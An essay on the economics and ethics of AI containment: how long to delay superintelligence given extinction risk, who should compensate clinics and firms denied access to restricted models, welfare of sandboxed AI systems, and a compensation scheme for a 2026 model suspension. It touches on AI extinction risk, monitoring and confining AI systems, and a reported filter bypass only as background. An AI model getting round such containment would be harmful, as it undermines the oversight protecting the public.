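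Some improvements matter far more than others, so ruling out half of them would not necessarily halve the speed of progress. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 calculations to develop, which 16 H100s could do in under two hours. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer was worth around two years of ordinary progress.

Barnett counted only the computing behind published successes, not failed experiments, so a cap might slow researchers more than his figures suggest. But researchers would economise under a cap, which could reduce its effect. The computing used to develop a typical improvement has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap could have more effect in future than it would have had in the past.

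The computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, a training run of 10^24 calculations five years from now would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. A cap on computing alone would then hold back progress for patients less than it seems to, but it would also protect people less. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into general AI methods, which makes the protection last longer and increases what people give up for it.

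### How much danger a year's delay has to remove

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 62 million a year out of 8.3 billion. Suppose a new AI would prevent every one of these deaths from the day it arrived, but might instead kill everyone. Delaying it for a year then costs 62 million lives, while each percentage point off the chance of universal death saves 83 million lives on average. For people now alive, the delay is worth it on average if

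cut in the chance of universal death > 62 million ÷ 8.3 billion, or about 0.75 percentage points.

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would lead to 6.2 million additional deaths, and it would have to reduce the danger by just 0.075 percentage points to make up for them.

The same calculation gives very different results for people of different ages. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%. At age 80, the rate is roughly 5%.

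| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Cut needed if AI would prevent every death | Cut needed if AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average person worldwide | 0.75% | 0.75 points | 0.075 points |
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0.07 points | 0.007 points |
| 80-year-old | 5% | 5 points | 0.5 points |

Suppose a year's delay cuts the chance of universal death by one percentage point, and AI would prevent every death. The delay then raises a 20-year-old's chance of survival by 0.93 points and lowers an 80-year-old's by 4. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, both gain from the delay. So the conflict between young and old depends heavily on how much AI would do for medicine.

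Serious illness can put a young person in the same position as an old one. Suppose a 30-year-old has a cancer that kills half of patients within a year, and AI could cure it immediately. A one-year delay would have to cut the danger from AI by 50 percentage points to offset that patient's risk of dying during the wait.

A ten-year stop would do roughly ten times as much harm through delay as a one-year stop. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. If a ten-year stop halved that chance, it would lower the risk of death by five percentage points. But if AI would have prevented every death during those ten years, the delay would raise the risk for people now alive by about 7.5 points on average, leaving them worse off overall. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, the delay would add just 0.75 points, and they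 would be better off with the stop. Nobody knows whether ten years would halve the extinction risk, and the first years might reduce it more than the last.

These sums leave out the time that new treatments need to go through clinical trials and reach patients. If that took ten years, a one-year delay would make no difference to somebody who was going to die next winter. It would harm people who would die in the eleventh year, many of whom are now about 70 and fairly healthy. Many deaths in poor countries come from diseases that doctors can already treat, so a cleverer AI would not prevent them unless somebody paid for clinics and drugs.

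The calculations also count deaths rather than years of life. If AI cured just one cancer, a saved 80-year-old might live another eight years and a saved 20-year-old another sixty. The calculations leave out the pain and disability that a delay would prolong. They also assume that a delay makes the world safer, although a badly run halt could push the work into secret projects.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

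Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, counts years of life. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it arrived and went well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once gives people a longer expected life than never launching it when

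(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a heart condition that will kill the patient anyway. The 97% limit depends mainly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

A choice between now and never leaves out the most useful option, which is to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

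delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the chance of universal death if the launch happened today and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (2.5%, or one in 40) and m₁ (one in 1,400). When the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
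|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress gives people little reason to wait and very fast progress soon completes the safety work. According to Bostrom, valuing distant years less usually lengthens the delay, as does assuming that each extra year matters less to someone who already has centuries. Expecting a much better life after the launch shortens it.

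His more detailed model assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In this model, the best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best release date then depends on the results of safety tests during the pause.

Bostrom accepts that the old, the ill and the poor should generally want superintelligence launched earlier than the healthy and comfortable should. A society that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore wait less. The main exception is the view that a life of about 70 years is complete and that more adds little, which gives priority to the young and supports a much longer delay. He rejects this view because illness is largely what makes old age unattractive, and superintelligence could cure it. He also cites a study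 of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

### Objections to Bostrom's sum

Bostrom's formula makes waiting look more dangerous than it is because it assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, over three times the actual rate of 0.75%. He chose 2.5% to give people an average of 40 remaining years, but this treats the risk of death as the same every year, when most people die late in life. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of 8 months. Replacing 2.5% with 0.75% raises it to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people would grow older while they waited, but still far above 8 months.

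The simple sum also doesn't distinguish between a gamble that everyone shares and a sacrifice of most people for the rest. Hardly anyone would accept killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, yet it would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Bostrom later treats extra years as less valuable, which rules out this trade. But with the value he uses, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls only to about 93%.

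A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. People also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people may be only one part of a more complicated ethics, but is worth studying separately. In the paper he argues that love for family roughly cancels out, since the old love their grandchildren and the young love their grandparents. That seems plausible, but the wish for the world to continue has no such counterpart and counts only in favour of delay.

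In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he shares Bostrom's concern for people now alive but reaches the opposite conclusion. Much of their disagreement is about how dangerous the next few years are and what a delay could achieve.

Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving research into military programmes or letting computing power build up, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they apply less to a short one that a leading developer takes on its own. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had set aside the risk to humanity's long-term future, which would have to count in any overall judgment.

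### Whether future people should come first

Anyone who gives future generations the same weight as people now alive will usually accept a much longer delay. Bostrom made this case himself in a 2003 paper on delaying technology. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years. A one-year delay gives up a millionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by just 0.0001 percentage points. Among people now alive, a cut that small would save 8,300 lives on average, while the delay could lead to 62 million deaths.

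Even on this view, other dangers to humanity limit how long it makes sense to wait. If war or engineered disease had a 0.05% chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI by at least 0.05 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old would need a cut of 0.07 points, so young people and future people have nearly the same interest in delay. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these two kinds of danger and finds that a few per cent of risk from AI could be a reasonable risk for humanity to take. People who care only about their own survival should accept more risk.

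If AI is delayed for a long time for the sake of future generations, some people now alive will die sooner than they need to. Someone born in 2300 can do nothing to repay a pensioner who dies in 2030, whereas a traveller in quarantine lives among the people she protects, and they can help pay for her stay. A government can borrow so that later taxpayers fund part of today's medical care, but that money cannot help anyone who has already died waiting.

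One answer is that people now alive inherited vaccines and clean water from generations they cannot repay, and so owe something to those who come next. This supports passing on a decent world, but it is a weaker reason for asking a sick person to give up years of life. A better answer is that an early launch also burdens people who cannot refuse. In the example of a one-point cut, launching a year sooner lowers every 20-year-old's chance of survival by 0.93 points for the benefit of the old. Children would lose similarly, and they have no vote. About 130 million babies are born each year, so by the end of a ten-year halt there would be more than a billion children who are left out of a calculation that counts only people now alive. Some of them would be grandchildren of people who died waiting.

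The disagreement about more distant generations is over whether preventing people from ever existing wrongs them. If it does not, those generations have no claim to a long delay, though today's children still do. If it does, future people are so numerous that the deaths of people now alive hardly change the total harm, and a tiny reduction in risk could justify almost any sacrifice. That is hard to accept as a rule for governments, which also have duties to the people they govern now.

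Bostrom points out that the people with power over a launch may never include the very old or the very ill. Each group of decision-makers could then find it sensible to wait, and by the time they were old, younger people who also wanted to wait would have replaced them. The young people who gain from the delay are alive at the same time as the old people who lose by it, so unlike future generations, they can compensate the old.

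## Principles for deciding who should pay

Young people who gain from a delay could compensate the old people who lose by it, but that does not show that the young owe the old anything. According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, philosophers considering a similar question about climate change have largely converged on three principles: those who caused the problem should pay, those who benefited should pay, or the wealthy should pay. Writers on public health add reciprocity, the principle that critics of Australia's quarantine fees relied on. The remaining option is to leave each loss with whoever suffers it, which is the default if nobody makes a decision.

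### Five answers for one clinic

Suppose a developer sells a model that finds flaws in medical software to 50 large hospitals but refuses 100 small clinics, because thieves could pose as clinics and vetting each clinic properly would cost $80,000. A refused clinic can hire specialists to do the same work for $60,000 more than the model would have cost. If all 100 do this, the refusals cost them $6 million. The refusals also keep thieves from getting the model and doing $12 million of damage: $8 million to the public, $3 million to the hospitals and $1 million to the clinics.

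The developer is right to refuse, because the refusals prevent twice as much damage as they cost and vetting would cost even more. But someone still has to bear the $60,000 cost to each clinic.

| Principle | Who covers the clinic's $60,000 |
|---|---|
| Those who create the risk pay | The developer, all of it |
| Those who benefit pay | The public $40,000, the hospitals $15,000, the clinics $5,000 |
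| Those most able pay | Taxpayers, by wealth: $42,000 from the richest tenth if they own 70% of everything |
| Those burdened for others get a return | The people protected, in money or another form, such as a free security check |
| Losses stay where they fall | The clinic, all of it |

Changing the facts also affects each principle's answer differently. If the developer goes bankrupt, the clinic can collect nothing from the creator of the risk, but it could still collect from the public or the hospitals. If the clinic belongs to a rich cosmetic surgeon, a levy on wealth also takes money from her, while under reciprocity she has the same claim as a charity that treats the homeless.

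### Charging the creators of risk

A party that pays for the danger it creates has a reason to create less of it. In November 1974 the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, suggested an agreement that would make polluters liable for some mix of the costs of preventing, controlling and compensating for pollution, according to *Introducing Climate Ethics* (2021) on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The costs of containment resemble the costs of preventing pollution. If the developer had to pay the clinics $60,000 each, it would look for a way to vet them for $50,000, which it has no reason to do at present.

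Philosophers object to the polluter-pays principle on the grounds that some polluters could not have known what harm they were doing, and that others are dead. Caney (2020), in *Notes to Climate Justice*, gives the example of a driver who buys a car because reliable experts say its emissions are low, when the manufacturer has fooled the test equipment. A company that builds a product on a model because the developer's safety tests looked good is in much the same position. An AI firm can also close while copies of its model are still in use. Caney (2009) gave the principle an important role but argued that it needed revising.

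The developer in the example owes the clinics $6 million because it restricted access to its model. If it had released the model to everyone, it would have owed them nothing, and the $12 million of damage would have fallen on people who might never have traced it to the model. Charging developers only for the costs of their restrictions would therefore reward recklessness. The principle works only if developers are also liable for the damage that an open release would do.

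### Charging those who benefit

A beneficiary can pay and still be better off. In the example, the public would pay the clinics $4 million in total for protection worth $8 million. Charging beneficiaries also doesn't require anyone to prove fault, and it is possible even when the culprit is dead, bankrupt or unknown.

One objection is that the public would be paying for protection against a danger somebody else created, like villagers billed for the filter on a factory's chimney. This objection is much weaker if "those who benefit" means those who gain from the dangerous activity, which is how climate ethicists normally use the phrase. The developer, which profits from selling the model, and the hospitals that use it would then pay. If the developer earned as much from the model as the hospitals saved by using it, each side would pay $30,000 of the clinic's $60,000.

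Some activities harm one group and accidentally help another. Mintz-Woo, a philosopher at University College Cork, discusses a principle for such cases called "polluter pays, then receives". The polluter compensates those it harms and may then collect from those who happened to gain. For example, a developer could compensate clinics it had harmed, then ask for money from software companies whose products its model had made safer. Those companies would surely object that they had not asked for the benefit.

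### Charging those most able to pay

One argument for dividing costs by ability to pay is that a $60,000 bill might close a small clinic, while a rich taxpayer would hardly notice a share of it. Taxing wealth also raises money when the party responsible for the risk is bankrupt and the people the measures protect are poor.

Charging people according to their ability to pay ignores who created the need for containment. A family that made its fortune from furniture would pay more than an engineer who built the model, and the developer would have no reason to make its restrictions cheaper. Rich and poor countries also disagree about what fairness requires. India said in its plan for cutting emissions that countries trying to fulfil their people's "right to grow" could not be made to feel guilty about development, and Donald Trump appealed to fairness when he took the United States out of the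 Paris climate agreement.

### Reciprocity

Silva, Dawson and Upshur (2016), in *Reciprocity and Ethical Tuberculosis Treatment and Control*, define reciprocity as a duty to respond fittingly and proportionately to someone who accepts a burden, cost or risk for the public good. They argue that very different moral theories support this duty. Some philosophers think returning good for good holds a community together. Followers of Kant can derive the duty from each person's equal claim to freedom, and those who judge actions by their results can point out that people cooperate more readily when others treat them well.

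Under the Kantian version of reciprocity, the state should offer basic supplies to everyone it isolates for tuberculosis, even someone as rich as Bill Gates. This differs from charity because people's claim depends on what they gave up, not on how poor they are. The compensation doesn't have to be cash. For example, a clinic might prefer to be among the first to get access when the developer next expands it.

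Reciprocity can also be a condition of helping. Responding to the travel bans that followed South Africa's report of the Omicron variant, Silva and Smith (2023) argue in *Data Sharing During Pandemics* that poorer countries should share outbreak data only if richer ones make enforceable promises to share the benefits and not to penalise them. They accept that this could make future pandemics harder to control. Before reporting a way around a model's filters, a security team could likewise ask for a promise that it won't lose access as a result, though users would be at risk while the two sides bargained.

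The clinic's claim to something in return is open to doubt, because it did not set out to help anyone; it asked for the model and the developer refused. A clinic that accepts the refusal when it could have borrowed a hospital's login does give something up for others, but this is a weak form of cooperation compared with spending months in an isolation ward.

It is also unclear how much it would be fair to pay the clinics in return. Each refusal costs a clinic $60,000 and saves everyone other than the clinics an average of $110,000, so the payment would be quite different depending on whether it was proportional to the clinic's sacrifice or to the benefit to others.

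### Leaving losses where they fall

Moving a loss from one party to another costs money. Somebody has to check the clinic's invoices, find out whether it would have used the model, and collect from whoever pays. That might be worthwhile for a loss of $60,000, but not for the $20 worth of time a chatbot user loses when a question is wrongly blocked. A clinic that expects no compensation also has a reason to reduce its losses, perhaps by replacing old software.

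This argument is strongest for small or avoidable losses and much weaker for a large loss that somebody imposed deliberately. Nobody chooses the victim when lightning strikes the clinic's server, but the developer chose which organisations to refuse, and deciding not to compensate them is another choice.

### Holm's argument for compensation

In *A general approach to compensation for losses incurred* (2020), Søren Holm, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, argues that a government can be right to impose a burden and still owe payment for it. He considers quarantine, isolation, voluntary distancing, vaccination and the special treatment of hospital patients who carry resistant bacteria. He assumes each measure is justified and well run, so nobody can claim compensation for a mistake.

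Holm starts from the duty not to harm people, which applies to the state as it does to everyone else. The need to protect the public can outweigh this duty, and then the state may confine a healthy traveller. But anyone who causes harm also has a duty to compensate for it. To decide whether something outweighs that second duty, Holm compares a quarantine that includes payment to the same quarantine without payment. The comparison between quarantine and no quarantine shows only that the quarantine is justified.

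Suppose a quarantine costs 100 people $10,000 each in lost wages and prevents $10 million of illness among a million others. That benefit justifies the quarantine but not leaving the 100 people unpaid, because the public gets the same protection either way. Compensating them in full would cost each of the million people $1. Losing $1 hurts far less than losing $10,000, so compensation raises total welfare.

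Holm's conclusion holds only when the benefit is widely shared, the harm falls on a few, and there is no particular reason why those few should bear it. Bad luck usually satisfies the last condition. Somebody who catches influenza on a crowded bus chose to take the bus, but did not choose the sick passenger or the shortage of buses. Holm also gives a practical reason to pay, since people comply more readily with a quarantine that won't ruin them.

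A claim to compensation can fail if a very poor country has no money to pay, or if the loss is as trivial as a temperature check at an airport. A government may also refuse someone who deliberately caught a disease to get the money. But Holm denies that a moral duty to comply cancels the claim. Firefighters have a duty to enter burning buildings, yet nobody concludes that an injured firefighter should bear the cost of the injury.

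Giubilini and Savulescu (2019) argue in *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics* that the state should compensate people when it forces them to do more than morality already required. In their view, vaccination is such a small burden that a government can require it without paying people. Going without antibiotics for a mild infection is a larger burden that calls for an incentive, and quarantine is large enough to call for compensation.

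The disagreement matters for AI because some philosophers think that the sacrifice morality can demand grows with the harm it would prevent. On that view, a clinic could have a duty to give up its whole business if a restriction might prevent human extinction. If compensation were due only for sacrifices beyond duty, nobody would owe the clinic anything. Giubilini and Savulescu avoid this by assuming an upper limit on what morality demands, whatever is at stake. Holm does not need that assumption, because he thinks even a sacrifice required by duty can deserve compensation.

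### A firm that never had the product

Holm's comparison applies well to customers who lost a model they were using, as Fable 5 subscribers did in June 2026. They were worse off than the day before. Refunding them would not have restored anyone's access to the model, so the government could have had the same protection with or without payment.

Compensation is harder to justify for a clinic that never had the model. A quarantined waiter loses wages he was already earning, but a clinic that paid its specialists $60,000 last year and pays them the same this year is no worse off than before. The developer has declined to improve the clinic's position but has not harmed it, so the duty to make good a harm does not apply.

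Holm also appeals to beneficence, the general duty to help people in need. This duty depends on how badly off someone is, not on who caused the trouble. A clinic close to bankruptcy would therefore have a claim to help even if it had never had the model, but so would one whose finances were ruined by a collapsed roof. The argument supports a safety net for clinics more than compensation for containment.

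His argument about total welfare uses a different baseline, in which nothing is done to limit the danger. With an open release, each clinic in the example would have saved $60,000 and lost $10,000 to thieves. The refusal therefore leaves each clinic $50,000 worse off, and the argument supports paying it that amount. But if each clinic would have lost $100,000 to thieves, the refusal leaves it better off, and there is no loss to compensate.

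The clinic's case is stronger if the danger has grown, because staying as safe as it was last year then costs more. But the criminals and whoever supplied them with a model caused that loss, while the restriction only denied the clinic a remedy. Refusing a remedy can still create an obligation to pay when only one remedy is effective and a government decides who gets it, because the government is then rationing protection, much as it would a vaccine.

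Holm's duty also falls on the state, so it fits a government-ordered exclusion better than a company's decision not to sell. His practical argument is weaker here too, because people can break quarantine, whereas a clinic cannot use a model that nobody will supply. The clinic might use an unmonitored model instead, so payment could still do some good. Holm leaves open how far his argument applies outside infectious disease.

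### Stopping a danger without paying

American courts have often held that the state owes nothing to people it stops from endangering others. In 1877 Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, for $10,000. Three years later the state's voters banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. Once the ban took effect, the brewery was worth at most $2,500 for any other use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Kansas did not have to compensate owners for such losses. Mugler still owned the building and could use it for any lawful purpose, and Kansas had never promised to leave its laws unchanged.

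A year earlier, Judge Brewer had taken the opposite view in a case about a different Kansas brewery. He wrote that "natural equity" forbade closing it for the public good without payment, according to the text reproduced in Oxford University Press' *State of Kansas v. Walruff*. He mentioned a glucose factory in his own city, a lawful and expensive business whose product some people thought unhealthy. If lawmakers came to agree, they could presumably close the factory on the same terms as a brewery.

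Mugler's position resembles a developer's more than a clinic's. A developer may spend heavily on a model that the government later judges too dangerous to sell, but can still use its chips for something else. The clinic only wanted to protect its own records. The Supreme Court distinguished stopping a nuisance from taking "unoffending property" from "an innocent owner".

Virginia's red cedars are a closer parallel to the clinic because they did no harm by themselves. Cedar rust is a fungus that must alternate between cedars and apple trees. It hardly affects the cedars but damages the apples, and in one year it caused 53% of the apple losses attributed to disease in Virginia. Fischel (2004) explains in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* that fungicides were too expensive and unreliable at the time, so the only practical protection was to cut down nearby cedars. A 1914 law let a state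 official order the cutting within about two miles of an orchard.

Casper Otto Miller, a doctor, owned about 200 large cedars along his drive. He had voted for the law as a member of the Virginia House of Delegates, where it passed 88 to 0. The state allowed his family $100 for felling the trees and let them keep the wood. It did not compensate them for the loss in property value, which they put at $5,000 to $7,000.

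In *Miller v. Schoene*, decided in 1928, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. Virginia had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apples, and letting the disease spread would have been "none the less a choice". The state could choose to save the orchards because they were worth more to the public. This is a good argument against treating it as neutral to leave losses where they fall. But it does not explain why Miller should have borne the loss, because Virginia could have cut down his trees and paid him, which is the alternative Holm would use for comparison.

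Virginia had planned to compensate the cedar owners. Its 1914 law, which apple growers drafted, provided for a fund from a special tax on apple trees, so that those who gained would pay. But most cedars were worth more as timber than standing, and opportunistic claims threatened to empty the fund. The growers began to resist claims for lost property value, and Virginia's highest court interpreted the law in their favour. West Virginia's courts did allow such claims, but the sums were so small that Fischel thinks calculating them would have cost far more than the sums themselves. He concludes that the Supreme Court decided Miller's case correctly.

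Fischel's evidence is convincing for wild cedars along a fence, but less so for Miller's drive, where a loss of several thousand dollars could have justified the cost of a valuation. Similarly, a clinic with a $60,000 invoice has a better claim than one that merely says it would have liked to try the model.

Some West Virginians had a different complaint, that felling cedars around Shepherdstown did little for the orchards because more cedars grew just across the Potomac River in Maryland, where West Virginia's law did not apply. Owners therefore lost their trees for almost no public benefit. A clinic that is refused a model could make the same complaint if thieves can easily get an equally capable one from another country.

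### Public burdens on a few

The Supreme Court ruled more favorably for a group of suppliers in 1960. They had sold materials to a shipbuilder that was making 11 small boats for the navy. Maine law gave them a lien, a right to payment from the value of the boats and materials. When the shipbuilder defaulted, the government took over ten unfinished hulls. Nobody can enforce a lien against the government, so the suppliers' liens became worthless.

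In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to pay the lienholders whatever their liens on the boats had been worth. The majority explained that the constitution's guarantee of compensation exists to prevent the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that, in fairness, the whole public should bear. Three justices dissented, arguing that the government had only used its right to acquire the boats and that destroying the value of a lien was not the same as taking the lien.

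The clinic would probably lose if it relied on this case in court. The suppliers had a property right and the government ended up with the hulls, whereas the clinic never owned any part of the model and nobody acquires anything from the clinic. The majority also accepted that some losses only result from lawful regulation and do not have to be compensated.

*Armstrong* supports the clinic more strongly as a moral principle, because 100 clinics are paying to protect everyone. But appealing to fairness does not settle which burdens the public should bear. *Mugler* suggests an exception for people whose own activity is the danger, and Fischel's history suggests another for losses too small to be worth measuring. Neither exception covers a clinic that wanted to protect its patients' records and lost $60,000.

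### Adding up losses or comparing complaints

The examples so far add up different people's losses. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that this is often the wrong way to decide what people owe one another. He would ask what objections each person could reasonably raise to a principle on their own behalf, and compare these one by one. In his best-known example, a technician is trapped in severe pain under equipment at a television station, and rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. The station should rescue him at once because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, however many people are watching.

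Suppose a restriction would save two million people $10 each in losses to fraud, but would ruin the owner of one clinic, who would lose $1.5 million:

| Decision | People who lose | Loss per person | Total loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No restriction | 2,000,000 | $10 | $20 million |
| Restriction | 1 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

Adding up the losses supports imposing the restriction, but comparing the strongest individual complaints supports rejecting it, because ruin is much worse than losing $10. Compensation removes this conflict. If each of the two million people pays the owner 75 cents, the owner loses nothing and each of them still gains $9.25.

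Compensation matters more on Scanlon's view, which judges a restriction by the strongest complaint against it, than on a view that adds up losses. If only total losses matter, the restriction is already justified and compensation makes the result a little better. On Scanlon's view, the restriction may be wrong without compensation.

Comparing complaints one person at a time can give absurd results when losses are similar, such as making a million people lose $900 each to protect one person from losing $1,000. Scanlon considers a compromise in which the number of people affected counts when their losses are close enough in seriousness. Under this compromise, the ruin of a thousand clinics could outweigh the ruin of one, but slightly slower chatbots could not outweigh a death, however many people used them.

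Risk is a harder problem for this view. Suppose the restriction also cuts each person's chance of death by one in 200,000. Across two million people, it would save ten lives on average. If we judge complaints before anyone has died, each person has only a slight complaint against going without the restriction, because the extra risk is so small, and the ruined owner's complaint is stronger. If we judge them afterwards, about ten people have died for lack of the restriction, and each of them had a stronger complaint than the owner. Much of containment protects people by slightly lowering a danger to a very large number of strangers. Supporters of Scanlon's approach must decide how to treat risk before it can give a clear answer about such measures.

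### Whether a confined AI system can bear a cost

If the clinic pays for the specialists by closing on Saturdays, its patients bear part of the burden, which does not appear in the clinic's accounts. Patients abroad have the same moral claim, though governments usually compensate only their own residents. Holm notes that when an outbreak can cross borders, the duty to compensate may extend beyond the country where it began.

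The AI system inside a sandbox might also be worse off, if it can be harmed. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that some safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if applied to humans or animals. Developers confine AI systems, watch them constantly, deceive them in tests, alter them and shut them down. Long, Sebo and Sims find a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and protecting AI systems that might matter morally, and they recommend looking for measures that do both.

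Sceptics doubt that a computer program can suffer. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive and that greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine conscious. If he is right, a sandbox does not burden the model inside it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people, who design and own robots, should not build any to which they would have moral obligations. She also worried that treating machines as persons would divert resources from people and obscure the responsibility of the machines' owners. Her worry applies to containment, because a developer could use its model's supposed welfare as an excuse for a cheaper, looser sandbox.

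Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model can suffer, and a developer keeps 10,000 copies of it in sandboxes. Because the copies are alike, there is a 99% chance that none of them can suffer and a 1% chance that all of them can, so the expected number of 100 is misleading. Even if they can suffer, confinement might not be what hurts them. A copy that never had internet access has not lost it, just as a clinic that never had a model has not lost one.

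If an AI system could suffer, it would have a claim to decent treatment even if it were dangerous. Some patients with incurable, drug-resistant tuberculosis may have to stay in isolation until they die. They endanger others through no fault of their own, and Silva and colleagues argue that society may owe them a great deal because they sacrifice so much. By the same reasoning, a developer could confine a dangerous system but would have to avoid harming it unnecessarily.

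Money would probably be of no use to the AI system. Better compensation would be to avoid tests that might distress it when other tests would do, and to store its weights instead of deleting them. The developer should pay for these precautions, since it built the system and profits from it. They cost little enough to be worthwhile even if the chance of suffering is small. Releasing a dangerous model for the model's sake would be far harder to justify, because the people it might harm can certainly suffer.

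## How compensation could be built into containment policy

A government or developer that accepts a duty to compensate people still has to decide who can claim, how to measure their losses, what to give them and where the money will come from. If it waits to decide until a restriction is in force, a small firm may run out of money before the first payment arrives.

### One claim from June 2026

Suppose a ten-person company in Ohio sells software that checks building plans. It moved its product to Fable 5 on 10 June 2026 and lost the model two days later, when Anthropic switched it off to comply with the US government's order. The company went back to the older Opus 4.8 until Fable 5 returned on 1 July. These invented figures show what the episode cost it:

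| Item | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Staff time to switch back to Opus 4.8 and test it | $4,000 |
| Refunds to its own customers for features that stopped working | $3,000 |
| Unused part of its subscription | $500 |
| Extra sales it had expected from Fable 5 | $8,000 |
| Setting up a second supplier afterwards | $5,000 |

A compensation scheme first needs a rule about who can claim. It could accept any business that used Fable 5 in the days before the order, which Anthropic could confirm from its records within minutes. If the rule also covered businesses that were planning to use the model, nobody could check their claims.

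The next decision is which date to measure losses against. The company had Fable 5 on 11 June, and compared with that day it lost $15,500, which is everything in the table except the second supplier. Nobody could buy Fable 5 on 1 June, so compared with that day the company had no extra sales to lose, and it lost $7,500. The later date seems fairer because the company relied on a product that was lawfully on sale, but it had only two days of sales from which to predict the extra $8,000. If the scheme pays only for costs that a claimant can document, the company gets $7,500 with either date.

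The cost of the second supplier is also documented, but having that supplier protects the company against future interruptions, including ordinary technical failures. The company would keep that benefit, so others have little reason to pay for the supplier.

Most of the $7,500 has to be cash, because credits like those Anthropic gave Glasswing members for using its models would not cover wages the company has already paid. Practical help is worth more while the model is still off. If Anthropic had lent the company an engineer for two days, switching back to Opus 4.8 might have cost half as much.

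For a small bank that never had access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, help in kind is better compensation than cash. The bank's loss is hard to calculate because it has no invoices from a suspension, and nobody can say exactly what the model would have found in its systems. Anthropic's staff could run Mythos on the bank's software and send the bank a list of flaws. The bank would get most of the benefit it had missed, and the model would stay with the people already cleared to use it.

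A scheme can also spend money before any loss occurs. Suppose a $2,000 grant lets the company build and test a backup, which would cut its loss in a suspension from $7,000 to $1,000, not counting the subscription. With a 10% chance of suspension each year, the grant saves an average of $600 a year, so it pays for itself if the backup lasts a little over three years. That is uncertain when models change every few months.

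A containment policy could also set a flat payment in advance, such as $400 a day from the third day of a suspension. The company was without Fable 5 for 18 full days, so it would receive $6,400 without submitting an invoice. Some companies would receive more than they lost and others less, but all would know what to expect and could borrow against the payment.

### Whether the state or the developer should pay

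Anthropic should refund the $500 for the unused subscription whatever the reason for the suspension, because it did not supply what the Ohio company had bought. Who should pay the other $7,000 depends on a dispute that the company cannot settle. If the government is right about how badly Fable 5's safeguards failed, Anthropic sold a dangerously faulty product and should bear the cost, as a carmaker does in a recall. The government should pay if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could produce the same exploit, because it would then have shut down a product that added little danger.

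The government should compensate affected businesses within weeks, then try to recover the money from Anthropic before an independent tribunal. It chose an order that covered every foreign national when it could have limited the order to particular countries. It would have had more reason to consider the narrower version if it had expected to compensate every affected business.

Different rules should apply when a developer withdraws a model voluntarily because it has discovered a danger. If the developer had to cover all its customers' losses, it might keep the model on sale while it looked for a cheaper solution. The developer should still refund unused subscriptions, but a common fund could cover customers' other losses.

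A compensation fund might not need much money. If 20,000 companies each claimed $7,000 after a suspension, the total would be $140 million. If customers spent $100 billion a year on AI models, a levy of 14 cents on every $100 would cover one such suspension a year. Customers would pay some of the levy through higher prices, so they would in effect be buying insurance together.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a way to collect such a levy, though its main aim is to replace taxes on wages if machines take over people's work. The levy would be a surcharge on the tokens that AI companies sell. The companies that rent out computing power would check the number of tokens, since a developer could under-report its own sales. Each government would tax the use of models by customers in its territory, wherever the models run.

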